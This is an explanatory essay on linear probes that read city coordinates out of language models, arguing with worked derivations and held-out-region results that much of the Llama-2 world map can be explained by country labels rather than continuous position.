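# Country membership or continuous position: what language models' maps of the world contain

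## How a map is read out of a language model, and how country knowledge alone could draw one

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. While it processes a city's name, it holds long lists of numbers internally, and a simple formula applied to those numbers gives a fair estimate of the city's latitude and longitude. When the estimates for thousands of places are plotted, the continents appear. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, drew the best-known map of this kind from Llama-2, a family of models trained by Meta. They offered it as evidence in a dispute over whether language models learn an enormous collection of superficial statistics from text or a coherent model of whatever produced the text, called a "world model".

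Information about which country each city is in could be enough to produce a map that looks like good evidence for a world model. Suppose the numbers that the model computes for "Lyon" encode that Lyon is in France, and nothing more about where it is. The formula that turns these numbers into a map position is fitted to true coordinates, so the fitting can supply France's location. The formula then places Lyon in France and Osaka in Japan, and the result looks right at the scale of a world map. Distinguishing this from a world model requires checking positions within countries, such as whether the map places Lyon south-east of Paris.

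### From a name to a pair of coordinates

A model splits a name into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. This list has 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. Gurnee and Tegmark ran every place name through the model and saved the activation of the name's last token at each layer.

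An activation is a list of numbers, which researchers usually treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Much of the field works on the assumption that networks represent features of their input as directions in that space, so that one can measure a feature by how far the point lies along its direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, include latitude and longitude among the features with published evidence of such directions.

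The tool for finding a direction is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio described in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to study what individual layers contribute. A probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products. One set of weights gives a latitude and another a longitude. To find the weights, stack the activations of n places into a table A with n rows, put their true coordinates into a table Y with two columns, and choose the weights W that make this quantity as small as possible:

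‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and the number λ sets how heavily. This is ridge regression, and it has an exact solution:

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, with predictions Ŷ = AŴ

Here I is the identity matrix. Without the penalty, several thousand free weights could fit chance patterns among the places in the table. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out one place at a time, predicting it from the rest, and keeping the value that predicted best.

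They fitted the weights on training places and scored the predictions on separate test places. This rules out a probe that has only memorised the coordinates of individual cities. It is much less effective at ruling out a probe that has memorised where countries are, because if Lyon is a test place, the training set probably includes Paris, Marseille and a few hundred other French places, which are enough to locate France.

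A well-known caution about probes is that good predictions show only that the information is present in a form a weighted sum can extract, not that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark say this themselves. In his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov calls the inference from a successful probe "less obvious" than it looks, since researchers have variously taken success as a sign of quality, readability or extractability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, still urge care about what follows from the mere presence of information. Maps raise a different problem, which comes before the question of use. A successful latitude probe leaves open whether the information present is latitude or country.

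### A latitude probe made of country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection against their own result, and it takes only a few lines to state exactly. Suppose that for a place x in country c the activation has the form

a(x) = v(c) + r(x)

Here v(c) is a direction that stands for membership of country c, and r(x) is everything else in the activation: that the place is a port, say, or that its name is Spanish. Let the country directions have length 1, and let them be at right angles to one another and to r(x). In effect, the activation holds one independent yes/no feature per country. Write φ(k) for the latitude of country k's centroid, meaning the average latitude of its places, and build the probe's weights by adding up the country directions, each multiplied by its centroid latitude:

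w = Σ φ(k) v(k), summed over all countries k

Now apply the probe to x. Every product v(c)·v(k) is zero except the one where k is c, which is 1, and r(x) contributes nothing. What remains is

a(x)·w = φ(c)

The probe therefore puts every place at the latitude of its country's centroid, and a second set of weights does the same for longitude. The activations supply only country membership, but all the geographic information comes from the φ's, which were fitted to the training coordinates.

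A three-country example shows how little the activations need to contain. Suppose they are (1, 0, 0) for every place in the first country, (0, 1, 0) for the second and (0, 0, 1) for the third, and the countries' centroids are at latitudes 12, 43 and 62. A probe with weights (12, 43, 62) reproduces those latitudes exactly. A probe could fit any other three latitudes just as well, with weights (62, 43, 12) reversing the north-south order, for example, or (43, 12, 62) swapping the first two countries. Any two of the three activations are the same distance apart, so nothing in them puts the second country between the other two.

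The assumption about v(c) seems fairly plausible, judging by the rest of the literature.

Gurnee and Tegmark expected Llama-2 to contain features for country membership. They noted that almost all the evidence that models represent features as directions came from binary or categorical features, and country membership is categorical. A few hundred countries also fit easily into 4,096 dimensions.

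Feature directions need only be approximately orthogonal for a linear probe to work. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give the usual explanation that few features are active at once and their directions are nearly orthogonal, so a regression can isolate one feature with little interference from the others. They add that a similar explanation holds for discrete features too, which makes it hard to argue from a working probe to a continuous quantity.

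Interference also scatters the predictions on the map. If r(x) is not quite at right angles to w, each prediction misses the country's centroid by a small amount that varies from place to place. French cities then form a cloud around the middle of France instead of a single dot, and the cloud can be mistaken for real local knowledge. The scatter reflects such knowledge only if it correlates with the cities' true positions within France.

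The ridge penalty shifts all of a country's predicted places together, towards the world average. With one yes/no column per country, and coordinates measured from the world average, the formula above gives each country a weight of n/(n + λ) times its centroid, where n is its number of training places. At λ = 1, a country with five training places is put 83% of the way from the world average to its centroid, and a country with 500 is put 99.8% of the way. *Shrinkage for Categorical Regressors* (2019) derives a related estimator that pulls each group towards the other groups, and this pull also weakens as the group grows. A probe that uses only country membership can therefore put countries with few training places in slightly wrong positions.

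If none of the training places are in a given country, that country's column in A is all zeros, and ridge regression gives it a weight of zero. The probe then has no information about where the country is. This is the weak point of the construction, and the reason to test probes on regions left out of training.

### How much of the score centroids can earn

The standard score for a probe is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

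R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a place's true latitude, ŷ is the predicted latitude, and ȳ is the average true latitude of all the places scored. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

The denominator, the total sum of squares, splits exactly into two parts. One measures how far the country centroids lie from the overall average, counting each country once per place. The other measures how far places lie from their own country's centroid:

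total = between-country + within-country

The between-country share, η², is the first part divided by the total. A predictor that knows each place's country and nothing else does best by answering with the centroid. Its squared error is then exactly the within-country part, so

R² = 1 − within/total = between/total = η²

No predictor that gives one answer per country can beat this. (In practice the centroids come from the training places and the score from the test places, which costs a little.)

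Take six places in three countries, at latitudes 10 and 14, 40 and 46, 60 and 64. The overall average is 39, and the squared distances from it add up to 2,582. The centroids are 12, 43 and 62, and the squared distances from those add up to 8 + 18 + 8 = 34. So η² is 2,548/2,582, or 0.987. Here is how some predictors fare:

| Predictor | Predicted latitudes | R² | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
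| Country centroids | 12, 12; 43, 43; 62, 62 | 0.987 | 0 of 3 (all tied) |
| Centroids right, each pair reversed | 14, 10; 46, 40; 64, 60 | 0.947 | 0 of 3 |
| Local layout perfect, countries 10° too far north | 20, 24; 50, 56; 70, 74 | 0.768 | 3 of 3 |

The centroid predictor has an R² of 0.987, but it cannot be used to tell which of two places in the same country is further north. The shifted predictor gets every local distance right but has an R² of only 0.768, because six errors of 10 degrees add 600 to the squared error. Moving some countries north and others south by 10 degrees gives the same score, so a single correction to the whole map would not always remove the errors. The oddest result is in the middle row, where R² is still 0.947 after every country is turned upside down about its own centre.

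This is because the squared error, like the variance, splits into a part from misplacing whole countries and a part from misplacing cities within them. Once the centroids are right, perfect local knowledge can add at most 1 − η² to the score, which is 0.013 in this example. For real places, *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports an η² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so the most it can add is 0.04 and 0.03. A model can therefore reach an R² around 0.9 on a world map with a great deal of local knowledge or with none.

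Barenholtz uses a second measure, of the local part alone. It is calculated by subtracting each country's mean from the true coordinates and each country's mean prediction from the predictions, then correlating what is left. This within-country correlation is 1 for the shifted predictor in the table and −1 for the reversed one. Centroids leave nothing to correlate and are scored as 0 by convention. The measure is insensitive to scale. Predictions of 11.8 and 12.2 for the first country, with those for the other two squeezed in the same proportion, would also score 1, even though they put every city within a degree of its country's centre.

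### Categories, positions, or regions within regions

A within-country correlation of zero would nearly settle the matter in favour of country labels. A positive correlation could be explained in two quite different ways. Modell and colleagues usefully define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. The set may contain a single value, in which case the feature is either present or absent. It may also be a discrete set whose distances follow a tree, or a continuous range such as an interval or a plane.

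Suppose the activations represent location only as categories, one per country. A probe would then predict the same latitude for Lille, Lyon and Marseille, except for differences caused by interference, which would be unrelated to where in France each city lies. Removing the country features from the activations should leave no location information for the probe to use.

If a model represents continuous position, Lille should come out north of Lyon and Lyon north of Marseille, with the gap between Lille and Lyon about twice the gap between Lyon and Marseille, as it is on the ground. Nearby towns on either side of a border should also come out close together. "Continuous" here describes how the activations are arranged, so it can apply to a finite list of place names. For example, the years of the twentieth century are a hundred separate items, but Modell and colleagues found that their activations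 in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, lie along a bent curve in almost perfect date order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the year and its position on the curve.

The remaining possibility is that the model has yes/no features for nested regions, such as France, Provence within France, and perhaps the area around Marseille within Provence. A probe can add these up just as it adds up country features, which puts each place at the centroid of the smallest region that has a feature. The probe then puts Marseille south of Lille, but it predicts the same position for any two towns in the same smallest region, and its predictions jump at the region's edge.

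A predictor can approximate position within a country from only a few regions. If a country's places are spread evenly from south to north and the country is divided into k equal bands, a predictor given only each place's band can explain 1 − 1/k² of the variance in latitude within the country. Two bands explain 75%, for a within-country correlation of 0.87, and four explain 94%, for a correlation of 0.97. A high within-country correlation would therefore show that the activations hold more than country labels, but it would be only weak evidence that the additional information is continuous.

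The regions also don't have to follow national borders. Gurnee and Tegmark conceded that their tests might not rule out a hierarchy of yes/no features that cut across countries. Examples might include "Mediterranean", "Alpine" and "Arabic-speaking". Such features would help a probe place cities within a country, and might help it place a country absent from its training data.

They conjectured that the true structure is a "discretized hierarchical mesh", which falls between the last two possibilities. In such a mesh, the model represents each place as a combination of its nearest reference points at several levels of detail. If a place simply belongs to one reference point or another, the mesh is a set of nested categories. But if a place can be 70% one point and 30% its neighbour, the mesh encodes position between the points and is effectively continuous.

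Finding the reference points would not settle the question either. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into features from a large dictionary, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) showed that this tool can cover a smooth surface with localised features, each responding to one patch. A "southern France" feature found this way could therefore reflect a category in the model, or only the tool's way of covering one patch of a continuous map. Better evidence would come from inside the smallest regions, where all order should disappear if the model uses nested categories but continue if it represents continuous position.

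## The 2023 Llama-2 world map and the test with whole regions left out

Gurnee and Tegmark took the names of 39,585 places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They dropped any place whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, as a rough way to exclude places the models had never learned about. They ran each remaining name through three Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They then fitted a linear probe to the last-token activations for four-fifths of the places and tested it on the rest.

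At a layer 60% of the way through the model, the probes reached an R² of 0.881 for the 7B model, 0.896 for the 13B and 0.911 for the 70B, averaged over latitude and longitude. A tenfold increase in size reduced the unexplained variance by about a quarter. Gurnee and Tegmark also replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can fit curved relationships. It improved the fit only slightly, which they took as a sign that the model represents position linearly. But this result does little to rule out country labels. If each country has its own direction, a weighted sum can already put every place at its country's centroid, and a more flexible probe would add nothing.

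Some features of the dataset make a place's country unusually easy to decode. About a quarter of the names came with a state or province attached, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front so that the last token would not be the name of a state or country. "Dallas County, Iowa", for example, became "Iowa's Dallas County". But "Iowa" still comes before "County", so for these names the model needs to have learned only where Iowa is. The sample also contains a disproportionate number of places in the English-speaking world. The United Kingdom has many more railway stations in it than any other country, so a probe could learn to move anything called a railway station towards Britain.

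### Leaving out one country at a time

The ordinary test set contains new places from countries that also appear in the training data. To test whether the probes could locate places in a country left out of training, Gurnee and Tegmark removed every place in one country from the training data, fitted the probe to the remaining places, and applied it to the removed ones. They repeated this for each country and compared the errors with those for the same countries under the ordinary split.

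If the activations hold only isolated country labels, the probe has no weight for the left-out country and puts all its places near the average of the training places. Chile and Mongolia, if left out, would land on roughly the same spot. If the model instead has one straight direction for latitude and another for longitude, the probe can learn both from the rest of the world, and leaving out one country should barely reduce its accuracy.

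Gurnee and Tegmark scored the predictions by proximity error. For one place, this is the fraction of all places whose predictions fall closer to its true location than its own prediction does. A 500 km miss therefore gives a higher error on the east coast of the United States, where places are crowded together, than in Siberia. For the 70B model, the average proximity error was 0.071 when the probe was trained on other places in the country and 0.164 when it was not. Random predictions would score 0.5.

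The comparison with 0.5 is too generous, because a probe with isolated country labels would guess the middle of the map rather than a random point, and the middle is a fairly good guess. Suppose places are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, and all the other predictions are exactly right. For a place at t, a guess of 0 misses by |t|, and the fraction of places closer to t than the guess is |t| when |t| is at most 0.5, and 0.5 when |t| is larger. The average over the line is 0.375. On an evenly filled disc, the same guess averages about 0.29. Real places are clumped, so the figure for this dataset would differ somewhat, but about 0.3 is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

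The 70B model still clears it, but the pattern of the errors is better evidence than their size. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for each unseen country beside its true location and the training average. The predictions were usually in the right direction from the average but not in the right place. A probe couldn't infer that direction from isolated country labels, so the simplest version of the country explanation fails. The error also more than doubled, which counts against the simplest version of the continuous explanation.

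### Why this was only weak evidence

Gurnee and Tegmark interpreted the result to mean that the model has some internal coordinate system, and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They called the result weak evidence for this, because yes/no features that cross national borders could also have produced it.

A small extension of the country-label model shows how. Suppose that each activation contains a feature for the place's continent as well as one for its country, both of length 1 and at right angles to everything else. Measure coordinates from the world average. In ridge regression, each weight comes out equal to the sum of the prediction errors over the places that have that feature, divided by λ. Every place in the continent has the continent feature, and each belongs to one of its countries, so

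w(continent) = Σ w(country), summed over the continent's countries in the training data

If there are m such countries, the continent's weight is m times the average country weight, so a typical place's predicted displacement from the world average is m parts continent to one part country. For a country left out of training, the country part is missing but the continent part remains. With ten other countries from its continent in training, the probe places it about 10/11, or 91%, of the way from the world average to the average of its neighbours.

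The continent feature does not have to be large. If it is s times as long as the country features, its share of the displacement is s²m/(s²m + 1). At s = 0.3, it would still move the unseen country 47% of the way. In both cases the unseen country lands in about the right direction but in the wrong place, as Gurnee and Tegmark found, even though nothing in the activations is continuous.

Language areas, climates and religions could all work in the same way, and several of them together would separate one unseen country from another. They would also cause characteristic mistakes. If the activations for Brazilian cities include "South American" and "Portuguese-speaking", a probe fitted without Brazil should place those cities too far east. "South American" would pull its predictions towards Peru and Argentina, but "Portuguese-speaking" would pull them towards Portugal, Angola and Mozambique.

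Checking the direction from the world average is also a coarse test. Every country in the Americas lies roughly west of that average, so knowing that a country is in the Americas is nearly enough to get its direction right. A more informative test would be whether Portugal lands south-west of Finland when both are left out, because a single "Europe" feature would put them at about the same point.

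### Principal components and space neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark had two other pieces of evidence on whether the model stores labels or positions. The first came from probes with far fewer weights, since a probe with thousands can memorise a great deal. They compressed the activations to their largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and fitted probes to those. As components were added, the probes' rank correlation with the true coordinates, which measures how well they put places in order, rose quickly, while R² rose more slowly. Gurnee and Tegmark argued that position must account for a good deal of the variation in the activations if it shows up in the first dozen or so components, and that the extra weights in larger probes serve to convert the model's layout into degrees.

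This is evidence against isolated country labels. If each country had its own independent direction, the first ten components would mostly pick out the ten countries with the most places, and places elsewhere would stay clustered near the average. But the result is compatible with categories that countries share. Thousands of places would share a "Europe" feature, so it would dominate the largest components, and four components are enough to separate five continents completely. Places would then be in roughly the right order before their predicted positions were accurate, because putting the continents in the right order already gives a high rank correlation.

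With more components, compression lowers the scores very little. Barenholtz fitted probes to the 300 largest components of Llama-2-7B and got 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, against 0.88 for both with all 4,096 dimensions. Three hundred components leave room for a separate direction for nearly every country, so the result no longer helps distinguish between the two explanations.

The "space neurons" were the more striking finding. A neuron here is a single unit inside one of the model's layers, with one number as its output. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some whose output tracks the true latitude or longitude of places of every type in the dataset. Nobody had trained these neurons on coordinates, and Gurnee and Tegmark called them very strong evidence that the model has learned spatial features and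 makes use of them. (The search did use coordinates, since it started from a fitted probe, but choosing one neuron leaves much less room for overfitting than choosing thousands of weights.)

The correlation does not show that the neuron's output varies smoothly with position. Since 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, a neuron that output only each country's average latitude would correlate with true latitude at √0.96, or 0.98. Even a neuron with only two output levels, one for the southern half and one for the northern half, would correlate at 0.87 if places were spread evenly from south to north.

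Gurnee and Tegmark also fixed individual space neurons of Llama-2-7B at zero, ran the model on Wikipedia text, and listed the ten contexts in which its prediction of the next word suffered most. For one neuron, all ten were about climate, and in seven the next token was a code for a type of tropical climate. For another, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten and "Western" or "Southern" in two more. In a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97, so the word's probability fell about sevenfold. These results show that the neurons affect the model's predictions, which a probe alone could not show. The words they affect most are names of regions and climate zones. This is at least as consistent with neurons that track broad categories as with neurons that track position on a latitude scale, though ten extreme cases are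 a small sample of what a neuron does.

### Leaving out a continent

When only one country is left out, a probe can still learn that country's shared features from its neighbours. Barenholtz removed the neighbours too, by leaving out each of five continents in turn and predicting it with a probe fitted to the other four. Barenholtz fixed the layer in advance, at 60% depth, so the left-out places could not influence the choice.

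R² computed within a single continent would be misleadingly low, because the coordinates of its places vary so little that even an ordinary error is large compared with their variance. Barenholtz therefore pooled the predictions for all five continents before computing R², and gave the median error for each continent separately. The table compares Llama-2-7B with Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, and with GloVe, a set of static word vectors (fixed lists of numbers learned from which words occur near each other). Each pair gives latitude, then longitude.

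| | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error in degrees, Africa left out | 19.5 / 16.9 | 17.5 / 25.8 | 24.7 / 32.9 |
| Americas left out | 26.6 / 152.5 | 18.9 / 142.3 | 19.1 / 141.9 |
| Asia left out | 6.5 / 70.3 | 9.0 / 63.2 | 12.0 / 76.9 |
| Europe left out | 34.4 / 23.6 | 39.7 / 26.0 | 37.8 / 38.7 |
| Oceania left out | 54.4 / 147.8 | 45.4 / 181.0 | 61.2 / 168.2 |
| Random split | 3 / 8 | 5 / 13 | 12 / 34 |
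| Pooled R², continents left out | −0.22 / −0.64 | −0.31 / −0.74 | −0.52 / −0.89 |
| R², random split | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.48 / 0.55 |

Llama-2-7B's scores drop from 0.89 on both coordinates to −0.22 and −0.64 when a whole continent is left out of the probe's training data. These negative scores are roughly what a probe would get by always guessing the average position of its training places, because leaving out a continent moves that average away from it. If the five continents had equal numbers of places, each continent's center would lie 1.25 times as far from the average of the other four as from the average of all five, and such a probe would score −0.56 times the share of variance that lies between continents.

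We can estimate that share from Barenholtz's other figures. A predictor given each place's true country misses about 4% of the variance in latitude. Within continents, its predictions correlate with the truth at 0.92, so it accounts for 0.92², or 85%, of the variance there. The 4% it misses is the other 15% of the within-continent variance, so about 26% of the total variance is within continents and about 74% is between them. The same calculation for longitude puts about 91% between continents. Guessing the training average would therefore score around −0.42 for latitude and −0.51 for longitude. These are only rough benchmarks because the real continents differ a lot in size, but Llama-2-7B seems to do slightly better than guessing the average on latitude and no better on longitude.

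When the Americas are left out, for example, the places on the other four continents average somewhere near 60° east, about 145 degrees from the middle of the Americas. A median error of 152.5 degrees is no better than guessing that average. Some of the smaller errors in the table are probably no more impressive, since Africa's longitudes and Asia's latitudes are close to the training average.

This is the result to expect if the model stores places by overlapping categories. When every European place is left out of the training data, the "Europe" feature gets no weight either, and only features shared across continents (a language, a climate) can help. The result is harder to explain if the model has one straight direction for latitude and another for longitude that hold across the world. But a continuous map that curves through the activations could fail in the same way, because a linear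 probe fitted to one part of a curve predicts the rest badly. Leaving out the Americas also makes the test severe because the remaining training data contain hardly any longitudes as far west as the ones the probe has to predict. Barenholtz tested nothing larger than the 7B model, while Gurnee and Tegmark's figures for unseen countries come from the 70B, so a larger model might do better on unseen continents.

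### How the map changes with model size

Another way to look for categories is to examine smaller models. If a map starts as a few continental clumps and only later spreads into countries, that would suggest the model learns regions first. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) repeated the world experiment on many models, using the prompt "Where is X in the world?", and mapped the results for four sizes of Pythia. R² was 0.34 with 14 million parameters, 0.55 with 160 million, 0.68 with 1 billion and 0.75 with 2.8 billion.

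They coloured the predicted points by continent, but they measured the size of the errors, not how tightly each continent's points cluster, so their results don't settle whether the points form continental clumps. A map needs little detail to reach these scores. By the estimate above, a predictor given only each place's continent would average about 0.82 over the two coordinates, more than any of the four Pythia models reached. In principle, the whole improvement from 0.34 to 0.75 could come from sorting places into continents more reliably.

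Barenholtz subtracted continental averages from the predicted and true coordinates. The remaining differences in latitude still correlated at 0.64 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.80 in Llama-2-7B. The probe therefore recovers more than the continent from both models, though knowing the right country would be enough to produce correlations of that size.

Godey and colleagues found that as models grew, errors fell on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not narrow significantly and errors became more unequal across countries. Probes also did better on places in countries whose names appear more often in the Pile, the text that Pythia was trained on, while a place's own population made no difference. The correlation with country mentions was mild, and it was not significant for the smallest model. Frequent mention might give a country a clearer feature of its own, which would produce this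 correlation. But local knowledge would produce it too, because countries that people write about often also get more text about their towns.

Predicted city positions do cluster by country in a study of two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. *More than Correlation* (2023) plotted predicted positions for major cities in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Japan, and found that each country's cities were concentrated in its real territory and clearly separate from the others. The study treats this as further evidence of a spatial world model, but country labels would produce the same four clusters.

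### Marcus's objection

Gurnee and Tegmark used the phrase "literal world models" in the first version of their paper, which spread quickly on social media. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that he had little doubt about the results but sharply disagreed with the argument. He wrote that text about a place correlates with its location because people mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes. Researchers had drawn rough maps from such correlations years earlier with much simpler methods. He also pointed out that the Llama-2 map puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean, which no competent person would do.

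The Atlantic cities are weaker evidence than they look, because a least-squares probe would place some cities in the ocean whether the model had a good map or only country labels. The probe is fitted to minimise squared error, so when an activation is equally compatible with two locations, the best prediction is halfway between them. If the activation for "Birmingham" fits the city in England and the one in Alabama equally well, that point is in the middle of the Atlantic. Gurnee and Tegmark warned that their dataset also contains many places that the models do not recognise, and the probe will pull those towards the average location.

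The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus consulted, noticed that the probe treats longitude as a straight scale from −180 to 180 whose ends don't meet. As a result, Pythia-2.8B's median longitude error for Oceania in the continent test is 181 degrees, although two meridians on a globe can be at most 180 degrees apart. This is a limitation of the probe's target, and a model could represent the globe as round without this kind of probe revealing it.

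Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) made a related criticism in *Position* with a deliberately silly experiment. They added random noise to the coordinates of places in ten leading football nations, combined them with country information and many random columns, and fed everything to a small, untrained neural network. A linear probe on the network's activations still produced a rough map of places left out of the probe's training data. They argued that a probe can recover coordinates from almost any large network whose input is correlated with them. But their network received noisy coordinates as input, whereas Llama-2 receives only names. Barenholtz's probes score 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude at the input to Llama-2-7B, before any layer has processed the name, and 0.88 for both at the best layer. So the trained layers do add information about location, even if much of it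 is which country a place is in. Altmeyer and colleagues also noted that Gurnee and Tegmark's revised paper makes more careful claims.

The tests with regions left out give Marcus a good deal of support on the central point. A correlation between regional vocabulary and position should partly carry over to an unseen country, because neighbours share vocabulary, but should mostly fail on an unseen continent. Both happened, and GloVe, which contains only such correlations, failed on unseen continents in much the same way as Llama-2-7B. However, the tests do not show that Llama-2 contains only such correlations.

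Davis proposed a different test, which was to ask the model for the distance between a misplaced city and a correctly placed one and see whether the answer follows the probe's map. He strongly expected that it would not. Holding out regions cannot settle this question, because it concerns what the model does with the information. Gurnee and Tegmark had hoped to intervene on the spatial features directly, but in preliminary trials their models struggled to answer basic questions about spatial relations without reasoning in several steps, which left little behaviour that an intervention could change.

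## Country averages as a baseline for the Llama-2 map

Leaving a region out of training tests whether a probe can locate places in a region it wasn't trained on. A more direct check is to calculate how well country labels alone would score on the ordinary test. Barenholtz did this in the revised 2026 version of *World Properties without World Models*, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places and their division into training and test sets. Country labels scored higher than Llama-2. This result should be interpreted with care, because the baseline is given each place's correct country, while Llama-2 is given only the place's name.

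### Building the baseline

The country-mean baseline gives every test place the average coordinates of its true country's training places. The place's name plays no part.

Barenholtz kept only the places whose names contain at least one word in GloVe's vocabulary, so that the same test would work for word vectors. That left 6,690 test places, about 85% of the original test set, under 273 country labels. (This is more than the number of sovereign states, so some of the labels presumably stand for territories.)

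To choose a layer for each language model, Barenholtz fitted a probe at each saved layer to 80% of the training places and used it to predict the other 20%. Layer 24 of 32 gave the highest R² in both Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. Barenholtz then refitted the probe at that layer on all the training places and scored it once on the test places, so the test places did not influence the choice of layer.

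The between-country share of the variance is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The baseline's R² is about the same, because the roughly 27,000 training places, nearly 100 per label, are enough to estimate the centroids well. The probe on Llama-2-7B scores 0.88 on both coordinates, and the probe on Pythia-2.8B scores 0.76 for latitude and 0.79 for longitude. The Llama-2-7B probe's squared error is therefore about three times the baseline's for latitude and four times for longitude. Even the 70B model's score of 0.911, measured on Gurnee and Tegmark's slightly larger test set, is below the baseline. None of these scores is evidence that a probe has found anything finer than country.

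### The same predictions at three scales

A nested comparison scores the same predictions again after subtracting continental averages, and then after subtracting national ones.

| | R², whole world (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within continents (latitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-mean baseline | about 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 | none |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
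| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.20 / 0.12 |

Within continents, the baseline reaches 0.92 from differences between countries alone, such as Finland being north of Italy. Llama-2 reaches 0.80, as one might expect from a model that usually but not always identifies the country correctly.

The baseline gives every place in a country the same position, so it cannot distinguish places within a country. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions have a correlation with true position of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Squaring these correlations shows that true position accounts for 12% of the within-country variation in predicted latitude and 5% in predicted longitude.

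A high overall correlation can easily coexist with a weak one inside each group. The sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), gave the exact relation between the two. His examples came from the 1930 US census. Across nine regions, the percentage of foreign-born residents correlated at −0.62 with the percentage who could not read. Among individuals the correlation was 0.12, with the opposite sign. Rearranged for a map, his equation is

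r = r_b · η · η′ + r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η′²)

Here r is the overall correlation between true and predicted latitude, r_b is the correlation between the countries' true and predicted means, and r_w is the within-country correlation. η² and η′² are the between-country shares of the variance in true and predicted latitude. With η² at 0.96, √(1 − η²) is 0.2. If about a tenth of the variance in Llama-2's predictions lies within countries, as the next test roughly implies, √(1 − η′²) is 0.32. The within-country term is then 0.35 × 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.02, out of an overall correlation of at least 0.94.

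### Replacing each prediction with its country's average

Barenholtz also removed the local detail from Llama-2's own map by replacing its prediction for each place with the average of its predictions for that place's true country. This keeps each country where Llama-2 puts it, right or wrong, but moves Lille, Lyon and Marseille to the same point. Removing accurate local detail would have lowered R², but R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

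These figures give a rough breakdown of the errors. After the swap, Llama-2's map leaves 7% of the variance in latitude unexplained. Four percentage points of that are the true spread of places around their country's centroid, so the other three must come from putting whole countries in the wrong place. Before the swap, the map left 12% unexplained. Subtracting the three points for misplaced countries leaves about nine for errors in arranging places around the centroid, compared with four if every place were simply put at the centroid. For longitude, misplaced countries account for three points and local errors for nine, compared with three if every place were put at the centroid.

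The same numbers show how widely the predictions scatter. Let E be the within-country variance of the true latitudes and D that of the predicted ones, both as shares of the total variance in true latitude. Deleting the local detail changes R² by

D − 2r_w√(ED)

The first term is the gain from removing the scatter, and the second is the loss from removing whatever was accurate in it. With E at 0.04, r_w at 0.35 and a rise of 0.05, D is about 0.09. The predicted latitudes therefore spread about 1.5 times as widely around their country's centre as the true ones do, and the predicted longitudes about 1.7 times as widely.

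Llama-2's predictions contain a real signal about where a place lies within its country. On average, the prediction for a place 4 degrees north of its country's centroid is about 2 degrees north of the country's predicted centre. But individual predictions vary around that average by more than true latitudes vary within countries. The local variation in the predictions is mostly noise, in the sense that this scatter adds more squared error than the signal removes.

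However, the replacement test can also raise R² when a probe orders cities correctly but exaggerates the distances between them. Suppose two cities lie 5 degrees north and south of their country's centroid, and a probe puts them 12 degrees north and south. The order is correct, but moving both cities to the centroid reduces each error from 7 degrees to 5. In general, the swap raises R² whenever the predicted spread, divided by the true spread, is more than twice the within-country correlation. With latitude predictions spread as widely as Llama-2's, the correlation would have to exceed 0.76 for R² to be higher with the local detail than without it. A rise in R² after the swap is therefore compatible with a good deal of local knowledge.

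### What the true label repairs

The swap uses the true country, which is a more serious complication. Suppose the probe puts Hamilton, New Zealand, halfway to Hamilton, Ontario. The swap moves it back to Llama-2's average predicted position for New Zealand, which corrects a mistake about the country. But the error budget counts the entire error as local, because it measures each prediction from the predicted centre of the place's true country.

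A few misses like this can make the within-country correlation low even when a map puts most places in the right order. Suppose true latitudes have a standard deviation of 5 degrees within countries. For 97% of places, a probe gets the order right but puts each place only 55% of the proper distance from the centre. It misses the other 3% by 40 degrees, north or south at random. The within-country correlation is 1 for the 97%, but 0.36 over all the places, which is almost exactly Llama-2's figure. The local errors are also about nine points, as they are for Llama-2.

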